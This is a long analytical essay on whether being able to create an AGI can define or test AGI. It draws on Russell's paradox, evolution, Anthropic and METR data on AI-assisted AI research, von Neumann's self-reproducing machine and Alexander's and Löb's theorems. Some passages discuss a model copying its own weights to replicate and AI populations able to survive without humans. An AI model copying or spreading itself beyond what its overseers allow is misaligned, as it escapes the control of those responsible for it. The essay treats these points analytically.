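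Bertrand Russell's paradox, which has the same form as the altered definition, concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Without the "not", we get the set of all sets that *are* members of themselves, and we can consistently say either that it belongs to itself or that it doesn't. *Set-Theoretic Hypodoxes and co-Russell's Paradox* (2024) lists this set and "This sentence is true" as the most frequently cited examples of a "hypodox". Researchers use this term for such undetermined cases, but they are still trying to define it exactly.

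Some people on internet forums argue that "human-level intelligence" fails in the same way as Russell's set. They say that people can think about their own thinking and learn how to learn, and that each such reflection is a new ability, so nobody could complete a list of everything human intelligence can do. They compare this list to the "set of all sets", which standard set theory doesn't allow, and conclude that human-level AI is not a meaningful goal. The suggested remedy is to do what mathematicians did after Russell and select members from a set we already have. For AI, that set might be the tasks people do in a modern economy.

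The remedy is sensible, but the argument for it fails because self-reference alone isn't enough to create a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is about itself and is simply false. To get a contradiction like Russell's, someone would have to show that a particular task must be both on the list of human abilities and not on it. The forum argument shows at most that the list has no end, which isn't a contradiction. Nobody can finish listing the whole numbers either, but we still know what they are.

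"Everything humans can do" also still works under the suggested remedy. The tasks that someone could describe in English in under a million characters form an enormous but finite set, from which we can select those that some living person can carry out. The selection will be vague at the edges, because it's sometimes unclear whether a person can do something, but vague terms such as "bald" are still usable.

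If one of the tasks on the list is "build an AGI", the definition becomes circular, like the pure definition, though not contradictory. It defines an AGI as a system that can do everything on the list, but we need to know what an AGI is before we can tell whether a system has built one.

### Checking one machine after another

The creation test also raises a practical problem, because each machine it produces must itself be tested. Suppose testers want to know whether x is an AGI. They ask it to make one, and it produces y. To find out whether y is an AGI, they ask y to make one, and it produces z. If each machine takes a year to build the next, then after ten years the testers have ten new machines and still don't know whether any of them is an AGI.

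This regress limits what testers can find out, which is a separate problem from the one the fixed points raise, whether there is a fact to find. Even if we settled the definition by choosing the largest fixed point, and every machine in an endless line could build the next, no finite number of these checks would confirm that they all could.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes Anne, who needs sugar and borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne has gained a bag, but nobody has lost one, so it seems to have come from nowhere. If the chain had been finite, the last lender would have supplied the bag. Similarly, testers who rely on the creation test alone borrow their verdict on x from a verdict on y, which they have to borrow in turn.

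Some philosophers think an endless chain can be harmless. The same entry describes a thought experiment by Graham Priest, in which each object in an endless row can become active only if the one before it is active and makes it so. Either all the objects are active or none is. If all are, the one before any particular object explains why that object is active. But nothing in the row explains why they are all active rather than all passive. An endless line of machines, each able to make only the next, is in the same position under the pure definition. If the second machine is an AGI, that explains why the first is. But nothing in the line settles whether any of the machines is an AGI, which is what the testers wanted to know.

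The testers can end the regress with an independent test, such as Andrew Ng's test of unfamiliar remote work. If y passes, their verdict doesn't depend on z. But they could have given x the same test at the start. Testing y also shows whether x can build a machine that passes. That is worth knowing, but they didn't need it to decide whether x is an AGI.

### Adding a base clause

The simplest way to remove the circularity is to list tasks that don't mention AGI and define an AGI as an artificial system that can do them. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is a standard of this kind. The statement "every AGI can create an AGI" then becomes a prediction about the systems that meet the definition, rather than part of the definition.

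Suppose H, M and N can all do the listed tasks, and the calculator and the self-copier can't. Then H, M and N are AGIs. The prediction is true of H and M but false of N, because N makes nothing.

This repair requires people to agree on the tasks, which they have not yet done. It also requires defenders of the creation test to give up the claim that an AGI must, by definition, be able to create an AGI. It may still turn out that every AGI anyone builds can do so, but defenders would need evidence for that.

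The definition is still circular if a defender joins the two standards with "and", so that an AGI must both do the tasks and make an AGI. "Nothing is an AGI" satisfies it, and in the example no other answer does. The calculator and the self-copier fail the tasks, N makes nothing, and M and H drop out as before. This rules out all five machines, although three of them can do everything on the list. If N could also copy itself, then H, M and N could all count as AGIs, but it would be strange for H's status to depend on whether N can copy itself.

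Joining the standards with "or" gives the definition a base clause, as in the definition of powers. A system is an AGI if it can do the tasks or can make an AGI, and nothing else is an AGI. We start with the systems that can do the tasks, add any that can make one of those, and repeat until there are none left to add. This settles every case, but it makes the creation test a second way to qualify instead of a requirement. A machine that could do only AI research would be an AGI if it could make an AGI. Alexander gets a base differently, by requiring that *all* of a program's outputs qualify, so a program with no outputs qualifies automatically.

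### Levels of creation

A different repair replaces the single term with a series of levels. A system is at level 0 if it can do the listed tasks. It reaches level 1 if it can also make a system at level 0, level 2 if it can also make a system at level 1, and so on. Each level refers only to the one below, so the definitions aren't circular. In the example, N reaches level 0, M reaches level 1 and H reaches level 2. The calculator and the self-copier have no level, because they can't do the tasks.

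Russell dealt with his paradoxes in a similar way, holding that "whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection". He arranged concepts in a series of orders, in which a definition can use only what earlier orders supply. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, was that "true" then expressed a different concept at each order instead of a single one.

Using levels has the same drawback, because "AGI" no longer has a single meaning. Someone has to decide which level counts as AGI, and any choice weakens the creation test, because a system can qualify without being able to make another system that qualifies. If AGI means level 1, an AGI only has to make a level 0 system, which may be unable to make anything. M would be an AGI, but its product N would not. If AGI means level 2, H is an AGI but M isn't.

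A defender could insist that an AGI must reach every level, but this largely restores the original requirement, along with the endless checking. If copying counts as making, the requirement is also easy to meet, because a program that can do the listed tasks and copy its own files reaches every level at once.

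## What would count as creating an AGI

People could mean several things by "create", and the difficulty of the creation test depends on which they mean. For example, if copying counts, an AGI can pass by duplicating its own files. If creating an AGI means inventing a new kind of machine, most teams at AI companies would fail, because they work mainly with known methods.

### Six senses of "create"

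Suppose everyone agrees that the insurance system, which can do every office job in a large insurance company, is an AGI, and testers ask it to create another.

The easiest way for an AGI to create another is to copy itself. A trained model is a set of files, mostly weights, that a computer can copy like any others. The insurance system would need access to those files and enough chips to run the copy, but it wouldn't need to know anything about AI. Training the same model again from scratch would be much harder. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the factors that together determine a model's weights, including the training data, the software versions, the type of chip and the random numbers drawn during training. Someone who has only some of these can't expect to get the same weights.

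Animals reproduce by a process they inherit and don't control in detail. The parents' genes combine, an embryo develops, and the young animal learns much of what it will know. A machine could do something similar by running the training program that its makers wrote. The new network would begin with random weights and learn from the data, and the first machine wouldn't have to understand any of the program's code.

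Blind search means trying things without any idea of which will work. An extreme case is a program that writes out every possible file in order, starting with the shortest. If some file contains an AGI, this program will eventually write it. But there are about 10³⁰¹ possible files of 1,000 bits, and a language model takes up many billions of bits, so no real computer could reach files of that size. Even with unlimited time, the program would write the AGI and carry on to the next file, because it has no way of checking whether a file is an AGI. Natural selection does better because it keeps what survives. Engineers can imitate it by varying a population of programs and keeping the best.

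AI companies train new models with existing chips, software and published methods, and change the training process where they think they can improve it. To create an AGI in this sense, the insurance system would have to plan the training, choose the data, write the code, notice when something goes wrong and decide whether the result is good enough.

A stricter tester could ask it to design a new kind of system, as researchers did when they invented the transformer, the type of network behind today's leading language models. The most demanding sense of creating an AGI includes making the tools, so the insurance system would have to keep the whole industry going, from mines and chip factories to power stations.

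### Makers without general intelligence

General intelligence has come from makers that had none. Chalmers uses this fact in an argument that people will build AI:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So people will produce AI before long, unless something stops them from using this ability.

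Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or forethought. People have both, so in principle they should be able to get the same result much faster. He admits that evolution might have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck, but thinks the argument still makes at least an initial case for its conclusion.

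The first premise also counts against the converse of the creation test, the claim that anything able to create an AGI is itself an AGI. Evolution produced general intelligence but isn't generally intelligent itself. Engineers could also run artificial evolution on a computer, which is one of the routes to AI that Chalmers lists. The program that varied and selected the candidates would be an artificial system, and it could be quite simple. If it produced an AGI, we wouldn't conclude that the program was an AGI too. This example avoids the objections that human minds aren't artificial and that natural evolution is a process rather than a system that could be an AGI.

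Parents have general intelligence, but they don't use it to make children. People had children long before anyone knew what a neuron was, and mice, which lack general intelligence, reproduce in much the same way. So having a clever child is no evidence that a couple knows how to make a mind.

Most people can have a child, so counting children as creations would help the defender answer the objection that most people would fail the test. But infertility doesn't make anyone less intelligent. And if the test counted any inherited way of reproducing, a machine could pass it by copying its files.

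### Extendible and non-extendible methods

Chalmers calls a method of making a mind extendible if people can easily improve it, and not every method is. Biological reproduction is now the standard way of creating human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. He points out that having better sex doesn't make the resulting children geniuses. Genetic engineering might change this.

Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar limit. Once a simulation matches the brain, making it more accurate won't make it more intelligent. People could run it on faster chips or modify it, but they would be adding another method. Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because whoever used one of them to make an AI could probably soon improve the program, learning algorithm or evolutionary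 algorithm.

The distinction matters mostly for what happens after the first AGI. A machine that could only emulate average human brains would still create AGIs, if emulations count as artificial, but each would be about as intelligent as the last. So a machine could pass the creation test without an extendible method, but an intelligence explosion requires one.

Extendibility doesn't separate engineering from evolution either. Artificial evolution is probably extendible, because it has an engineer, which natural evolution lacked, who can look at the results and change the algorithm.

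### Excluding evolution but not AI companies

Chalmers notices that evolution might count as a case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. He sets it aside in a footnote, saying that he takes creation to involve "a more direct mechanism than this", but he doesn't say how direct the mechanism must be.

AI companies also rely on automatic search when they train a model, so a condition strict enough to exclude evolution might exclude the companies too.

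Whether a system counts as having created an AGI shouldn't depend on whether its work was novel. Evolution would meet that condition, since there were no human minds before it produced them, while much good AI research contains little that is new. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts to work on small AI research problems and had a language model classify their solutions. The model classified 20% as following an existing recipe, 72% as combining published parts, 8% as making a structural change to at least one part, and none as containing a part that was new to the literature. The experts had only 40 hours of computing time, which isn't much for inventing something, but they were doing the sort of work that improves AI systems.

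Limiting the resources would exclude evolution, which took more than three billion years to get from the first cells to people. AI companies could still qualify under a limit of ten years and a few large data centres. But this excludes evolution only for being slow, so a blind search that got lucky within ten years would still count.

Requiring that the creator design the AGI seems more promising, because evolution had no plan. However, AI developers don't know what each weight in their models is for, whereas an engineer who designs a bridge knows what each beam is for. If designing something means specifying how it will work inside, AI developers don't design their models. If it only means setting up a process to get a certain kind of product, they do, and evolution still doesn't count as a designer because it had no purpose.

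The weaker meaning of design works well if we add that the creator must be able to respond to failure. The creator has to aim at an AGI, choose methods it has some reason to expect to work, and change them when they don't. We can call this steering. AI companies steer the training of their models, even though they can't interpret the finished weights. Parents don't steer the growth of a child's brain, and a machine that merely starts an inherited training program doesn't steer the training.

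Testers can check for steering without knowing how a machine works inside. They could put a fault in the training program or forbid a standard method, then see whether the machine still produces a working model.

Even with this condition, a machine that creates an AGI isn't necessarily an AGI itself, because a machine that could only do AI research might meet the condition.

### Standards that include production

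Some people include a kind of production in their standard for AGI, or in a standard they prefer to it. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defines AGI as AI powerful enough to continue civilisation independently if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had a robot body. Coinlive reports that he considers this very hard to measure. But he thinks it captures the difference people sense between familiar AI and AGI, which he describes as a change from a tool that constantly needs human input to a self-sufficient form of life.

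In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a similar milestone in Planned Obsolescence, the "self-sufficient AI population", as a replacement for AGI rather than a definition of it. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supply, that could make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

At first, the population would have to keep its equipment working. With hardware like today's, that means using robots to maintain the power grid, the buildings and the chips. It might be able to make more copies for a while by rewriting its software to run on fewer chips. After that, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips onto them and build new power stations. To keep growing, it would have to find new materials and sources of energy as the old ones ran out. Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond what people know.

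Cotra's milestone depends on what people have handed over to AI as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to run every power station, but if people were still running them when everyone died, it might not manage to build enough robots in time. In Chalmers's terms, it would have the capacity but lack favourable circumstances. Cotra sees this dependence as an advantage. She expects companies to automate their production as soon as AI can do the work, and thinks anyone who expects otherwise has a real disagreement with her about the future.

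Neither standard is circular, because we can tell whether machines are sustaining civilisation or themselves without first deciding what an AGI is. Cotra's standard also makes a fair comparison because it compares a whole population of machines with humanity, which can keep the chip industry running even though no single person could.

Both standards are flawed as tests of general intelligence, though, because a population of machines could be as intelligent as we are and still need us, just as people in cities need farmers. Self-sufficiency doesn't guarantee intelligence either, since bacteria lived without us for most of the Earth's history. Sustaining today's AI would take great intelligence mainly because chips are so hard to make. Cotra's standard also doesn't require the machines to design a better successor. She expects they would quickly train one, but leaves this out to keep the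 threshold low.

Hatta uses a lower standard, defining an AGI as an AI system "capable of recursive self-improvement or self-replication". He uses this definition in a proposal for how outsiders could reconstruct and check AI systems that modify themselves. He takes it from an earlier paper, which followed Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of guidelines from a conference on beneficial AI.

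Principle 22, which doesn't mention AGI, requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". The "or" makes sense in a safety rule, because a program that spreads out of control can do damage even if it isn't clever. It would make a definition of AGI far too broad. If someone attached a program that recognises cats in photographs to a computer worm, which spreads copies of itself across networks, the result would be an AI system capable of self-replication, but hardly anyone would call it an AGI.

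### What AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it uses AI to build AI. It reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still chose the goals, and engineers directed and reviewed much of the work.

The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) notes that coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown eightfold. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He says some of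 his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The finding that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching training runs for problems, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. It calls these ratings "quite subjective". Leading means level 4, where a person still corrects the system's course and approves the result. At level 5, which Claude had not reached, a system would find a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution and put it into use without human involvement, according to Mint.

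We can't read 26% as a quarter of the ability to build an AI system. A machine that could do 99% of the work but failed at one indispensable task couldn't build a successor alone. But an AI system may not need to do everything on a list of human tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which could be unnecessary if AI systems have other ways to communicate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether all this help makes the models improve faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.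 METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

The estimate is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

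The Indian Express also reports that employees who used the company's strongest internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimated its help, or much of that help hasn't yet led to better models.

METR found that people were still in control and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including, in his summary, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

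### How well AI does research

AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of the people working with it in a company's internal figures. Jaffe and Sherburn tested one research skill by itself, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. The model under test described each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The eight tasks included selecting training data and training language models, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single chip.

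The human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in planning experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

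People had already chosen the problems, though, and provided a quick and reliable way to score the solutions. Researchers at AI companies often have to devise their own measures of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best human researchers measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

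None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a part new to the literature, which means the models succeeded by adjusting and combining known methods. The experts' solutions contained no new parts either, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive on such tasks.

AI has also improved other AI systems in ways that matter outside a test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in a language model. The best methods reduced these behaviours significantly and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. But the agents had a target, because tests for each kind of behaviour already existed. They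 also retrained an existing model instead of building one from scratch.

Agents had more freedom in a project that Anthropic describes. They worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, with a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

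Steering also involves choosing goals and noticing dead ends, but there is less evidence about these skills. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the April 2026 model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but doesn't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person's choice could have been better.

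People disagree about how much this remaining human work matters. Some think choosing the right problem is the most important part of research, so a system that can't do it is only a capable assistant. Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that's right, a machine with fairly ordinary judgement might be able to train a successor. But it would still have to decide for itself what to try and when to stop, and Anthropic says Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals.

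### Which senses current AI meets

People disagree about whether any current system is an AGI, so a more useful question is whether a current system can create another about as capable as itself.

An AGI can create another AGI by copying itself. Current models can run commands on a computer, and copying files takes only a command. People would have to give the model access to its own weights, and it would need chips to run the copy, but these requirements affect its opportunity to make a copy rather than its ability.

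A model could also start a training program that people had written, as in the comparison with animal reproduction. But large training runs often go wrong, and someone has to keep them running. Claude can do some of this. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer pointed Claude at the problem, and it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Claude did no fully autonomous work in any area Anthropic measured, so there is no good evidence yet that a model can keep a full-sized training run going to the end by itself.

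Any computer can start a blind search. But today's leading models came from guided training, and nobody has shown that a model could produce an equally capable system by searching blindly.

People and AI now use existing tools to train successor AI systems, and AI does a large part of the work. AI does not yet do this alone at full scale. In small experiments, once people have set the goal and how results are scored, AI can already plan the work and respond to failures, often better than experts.

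The evidence doesn't show that AI can design a new kind of system. Few people have designed one either, and a 40-hour task is a poor test of whether AI can.

Keeping the whole industry going is the task furthest from what AI can do now. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities they would need to survive without people. She thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

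## Mathematical results on machines that make machines

Most machines make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool that cuts screws is more complicated than a screw, and the factory that builds machine tools is more complicated still. If a maker always had to be more complicated than its product, each generation of AGIs would be simpler than the one that built it.

The mathematician John von Neumann took this belief seriously in the 1940s. Quotewise's *John von Neumann* quotes him describing the strong impression that an organisation that makes something is "necessarily more complicated, of a higher order" than its product. This impression came from artificial machines. Living things suggest the opposite, because animals have offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated ones. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could do the same.

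### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The design comes from von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948. He imagined a reservoir in which large numbers of simple machine parts, of about a dozen kinds, float around. A machine in the reservoir can collect and assemble these parts.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a constructor, a copier and a controller. The constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine. The copier duplicates any description without interpreting it. The controller operates the other two in the right order. He called the three together D.

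Suppose we write a description of D and insert it into D. The machine then works as follows:

1. The constructor reads the description and builds a new D.
2. The copier duplicates the description.
3. The controller inserts the duplicate into the new D and releases it.

The new machine is a D that contains a description of D, exactly like the original.

This solves the old puzzle of how a machine can build itself from a complete plan, which seems to need to include a plan of itself, and so on forever. Von Neumann's description covers only D, not itself. The machine uses the description once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, describes this double use as the fundamental feature of the design.

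A self-copying program can use the same trick, and so can an English instruction:

*Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."*

Anyone who obeys this will write out the whole instruction again.

Von Neumann completed a detailed design only for a simplified world, a grid of squares that can each be in a small number of states. According to *From Idea to Reality*, one machine and its description would fill about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran a version on a computer until 1995. The design doesn't provide for fuel or repairs, so it is far from a factory that could reproduce itself.

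### The threshold of complexity

If the description covers D plus some other device, F, the machine builds an F each time it reproduces. If the part about F is accidentally changed, the offspring can still reproduce, but they build a different device instead of F. Von Neumann compared such changes to mutations. A line of machines could therefore become more capable over many generations, as living things have.

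A fixed constructor can build something more complicated than itself. Von Neumann explained that a more complicated product needs a longer description, which someone has to supply. The constructor adds nothing to the design. If we gave it a complete description of an AGI, it would build the AGI, but the constructor would be no more intelligent than a printing press that prints a physics textbook. The hard part of building an AGI is writing the description.

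Von Neumann concluded that the old belief that a machine can make only machines less complicated than itself holds only below a certain minimum level of complexity. Above that level, machines can reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities".

He demonstrated that self-reproduction is possible, but his claim about a complexity threshold is closer to a conjecture. He wrote that complexity at the lower levels is "probably" degenerative, gave no figure for the threshold, and described his results as crude steps towards a rigorous concept of complexity.

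### Offspring that can prove more

Machines that prove theorems can be compared more exactly. Such a machine starts from a list of axioms and prints everything that follows from them by logic. One machine is stronger than another if it prints all the other's theorems and some more. In 1964, the logician John Myhill showed that a theorem-proving machine can build a stronger one, which can build a still stronger one, and so on without end.

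Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a simple way to make such a series. Suppose machine 0 has the usual axioms of arithmetic, and these axioms are true. The theorem implies that machine 0 can't prove the statement "machine 0 never prints a contradiction", although the statement is true. But it can write the program for machine 1, which has the same axioms plus this statement. Machine 1 can then build machine 2 by adding "machine 1 never prints a contradiction". Every added axiom is true, so none of the machines ever prints a falsehood.

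A machine can therefore make, on its own, a machine that surpasses it in a precise sense, and its descendants can do the same forever. However, machine 0 can't prove that machine 1 is free of contradictions. Machine 1 has all of machine 0's axioms, so such a proof would also show that machine 0 is free of contradictions, which machine 0 can't prove.

### Programs that print programs

Alexander asks what follows if the maker *does* know that its product is sound. He looks for a mathematical structure that captures an AGI's ability to write AGIs. "A program that prints programs" captures only the ability to write programs. "A program that prints programs that print programs" goes one step further but has the same fault. Alexander wants a kind of program, X, such that a program is an X if and only if it prints only Xs.

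This is circular, but he makes it precise by choosing the smallest set of programs such that a program is in the set if and only if all its outputs are. The set isn't empty, because a program with no outputs meets the condition automatically. The condition alone doesn't settle whether programs that copy themselves belong, but choosing the smallest set excludes them.

Alexander calls the programs in this set intuitive ordinal notations, because each one stands for an ordinal number:

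| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that adds another "Print" each time | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| A program that prints the loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |

Ordinals extend the whole numbers. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. ω·2 comes after all of those, then eventually ω·3, and ω² comes after every ω·n. The ordinal of a program is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all its outputs. The loop prints programs for every whole number, so its ordinal is ω.

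Counting down through the ordinals always ends, though it can take as many steps as we like. Any step down from ω lands on a whole number, perhaps a million, and from there at most a million steps remain. From ω·2 we could step down to ω plus a million, but within a million and one more steps we would be below ω. With fractions, we can go down forever, from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on.

### Why a parent outranks its child

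Alexander's AGIs are idealised. An AGI *knows* a fact if it would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. It also knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. It is *truthful* if everything it knows is true.

The intelligence of a truthful AGI is then the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program it knows to be a notation. If an AGI recognised the programs for all the whole numbers but for no larger ordinal, its intelligence would be ω.

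Larger ordinals are connected with intelligence because writing notations for them takes insight. To get past 0, 1 and 2, someone has to notice the pattern and write a loop, and to get much further they have to find patterns among the loops. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, conjectures that each such leap requires strictly greater intelligence than the one before. No AGI can reach the top of this scale, because a program that printed all the notations and nothing else would also be a notation, so its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

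Now suppose a truthful AGI, X, creates a truthful AGI, Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. The theorem is that X has a higher rank than Y. The proof goes like this:

1. If someone told Y to spend eternity listing the notations it knows, it would produce a list. Since Y is a program, some program P prints exactly that list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write P. It doesn't have to run either program.
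3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation.
4. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is one.
5. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the notations Y knows, which is how we defined Y's rank.
6. X's rank is greater than the ordinal of every notation X knows, including P. It is therefore greater than Y's rank.

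The theorem also covers an AGI that rewrites itself, if we count the new version as the child. It still applies if X used random numbers and knows only that Y is one of several possible AGIs. To know that Y is truthful, X would have to know that every one of those AGIs is.

### Lone parents and collaborating parents

If X₁ creates X₂, which creates X₃, and so on, and each parent knows its child's code and knows that the child is truthful, then each AGI has a lower rank than its parent. These ranks are ordinals, which cannot decrease forever, so the line must end.

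Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no organism can fertilise itself for an endless series of generations. Even plants that usually fertilise themselves occasionally cross with others, for example when a storm damages the part that keeps their pollen in.

The 2019 paper also has a version of its result that doesn't mention intelligence. One agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. There is no endless sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next. This holds even if ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence.

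Two parents can avoid the limit. Suppose X and X′ build Y together, each writing part of the code and keeping it secret from the other. If they trust each other, they can both trust Y. But neither knows all of Y's code, so neither can write P, and Y may outrank them both.

This exception is also limited, because Y would rank below a single AGI that created both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs. Alexander speculates that people could keep AGI under control by creating only one, which would limit how far it could reproduce.

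The ban on endless lines sets no maximum number of generations, so an AGI with an infinite rank could have a line of a billion descendants. It also allows a single parent to keep improving its designs. The 2019 paper describes a master agent that spends eternity designing agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master agent itself.

### Limits of the theorem

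The measure covers only mathematical knowledge, so it wouldn't matter to an insurance company that uses an AGI to settle claims. Alexander admits that an AGI could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the measure.

A child of lower rank may also be more useful than its parent. Alexander points out that a child Y might be so much faster than its parent X that X couldn't feasibly simulate it. He thinks descendants might at first seem more practical while their knowledge declines. If they lost only knowledge of enormous ordinals, the decline might go unnoticed outside mathematics for a very long time.

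The theorem also doesn't apply to AI systems as people now build them. Developers have a model's weights and the software that runs them, so in the relevant sense they have its code. But they don't know that it is truthful, and language models sometimes assert falsehoods. Developers test whether a model is reliable enough, but they don't learn from this that everything it believes is true. Without that knowledge, the proof fails at step 3.

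A child can outrank its parent if the parent doesn't have to know that the child is truthful. Suppose some program stands for an ordinal at or above X's rank, but X doesn't know that the program is a notation. X could guess that it is and build a child that has all of X's knowledge plus the guess as an axiom. The guess is right, so the child is truthful, and it has a higher rank than X. This resembles machine 0 and machine 1, except that machine 1's extra theorems need not give it a higher ordinal rank.

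The 2019 paper therefore goes too far in presenting the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The theorem restricts what a maker can both make and fully vouch for. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better designers, doesn't require makers to vouch for what they make.

### Copies and Löb's theorem

Von Neumann's machine can copy itself, and so can Alexander's AGI if it knows its own code. But the AGI can't also know that the copy is truthful. A parent that knows its child's code and truthfulness must outrank the child, and an AGI can't outrank an exact copy of itself. Alexander also derives this from versions of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that an idealised truthful AGI can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

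Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It concerns an AI that acts only when it can prove, from certain axioms, that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, the AI has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The only information it has in advance is that the successor will have proved each action safe. So it has to prove, for every action, that if the axioms prove the action safe, then the action is safe.

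Löb's theorem makes this impossible. According to the theorem, if a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic proves "if the axioms prove P, then P", it also proves P. An AI that could prove the general statement about safety could therefore prove that every action is safe, including detonating a bomb in a city.

The proof uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If the axioms prove L, then P." Assume that the axioms prove "if the axioms prove P, then P". We can then reason from the axioms as follows:

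1. Suppose the axioms prove L. Then they also prove that they prove L, and these two together give a proof of P.
2. If the axioms prove P, then P is true, by our assumption.
3. So if the axioms prove L, then P is true. This is exactly what L states, so we have proved L.
4. Since the axioms prove L, and L states that P follows from this, the axioms prove P.

The AI could instead give its successor weaker axioms, whose reliability it can prove. But the successor would face the same problem and have to weaken the axioms again for its own successor. The machines would lose something in each generation, as Alexander's AGIs do.

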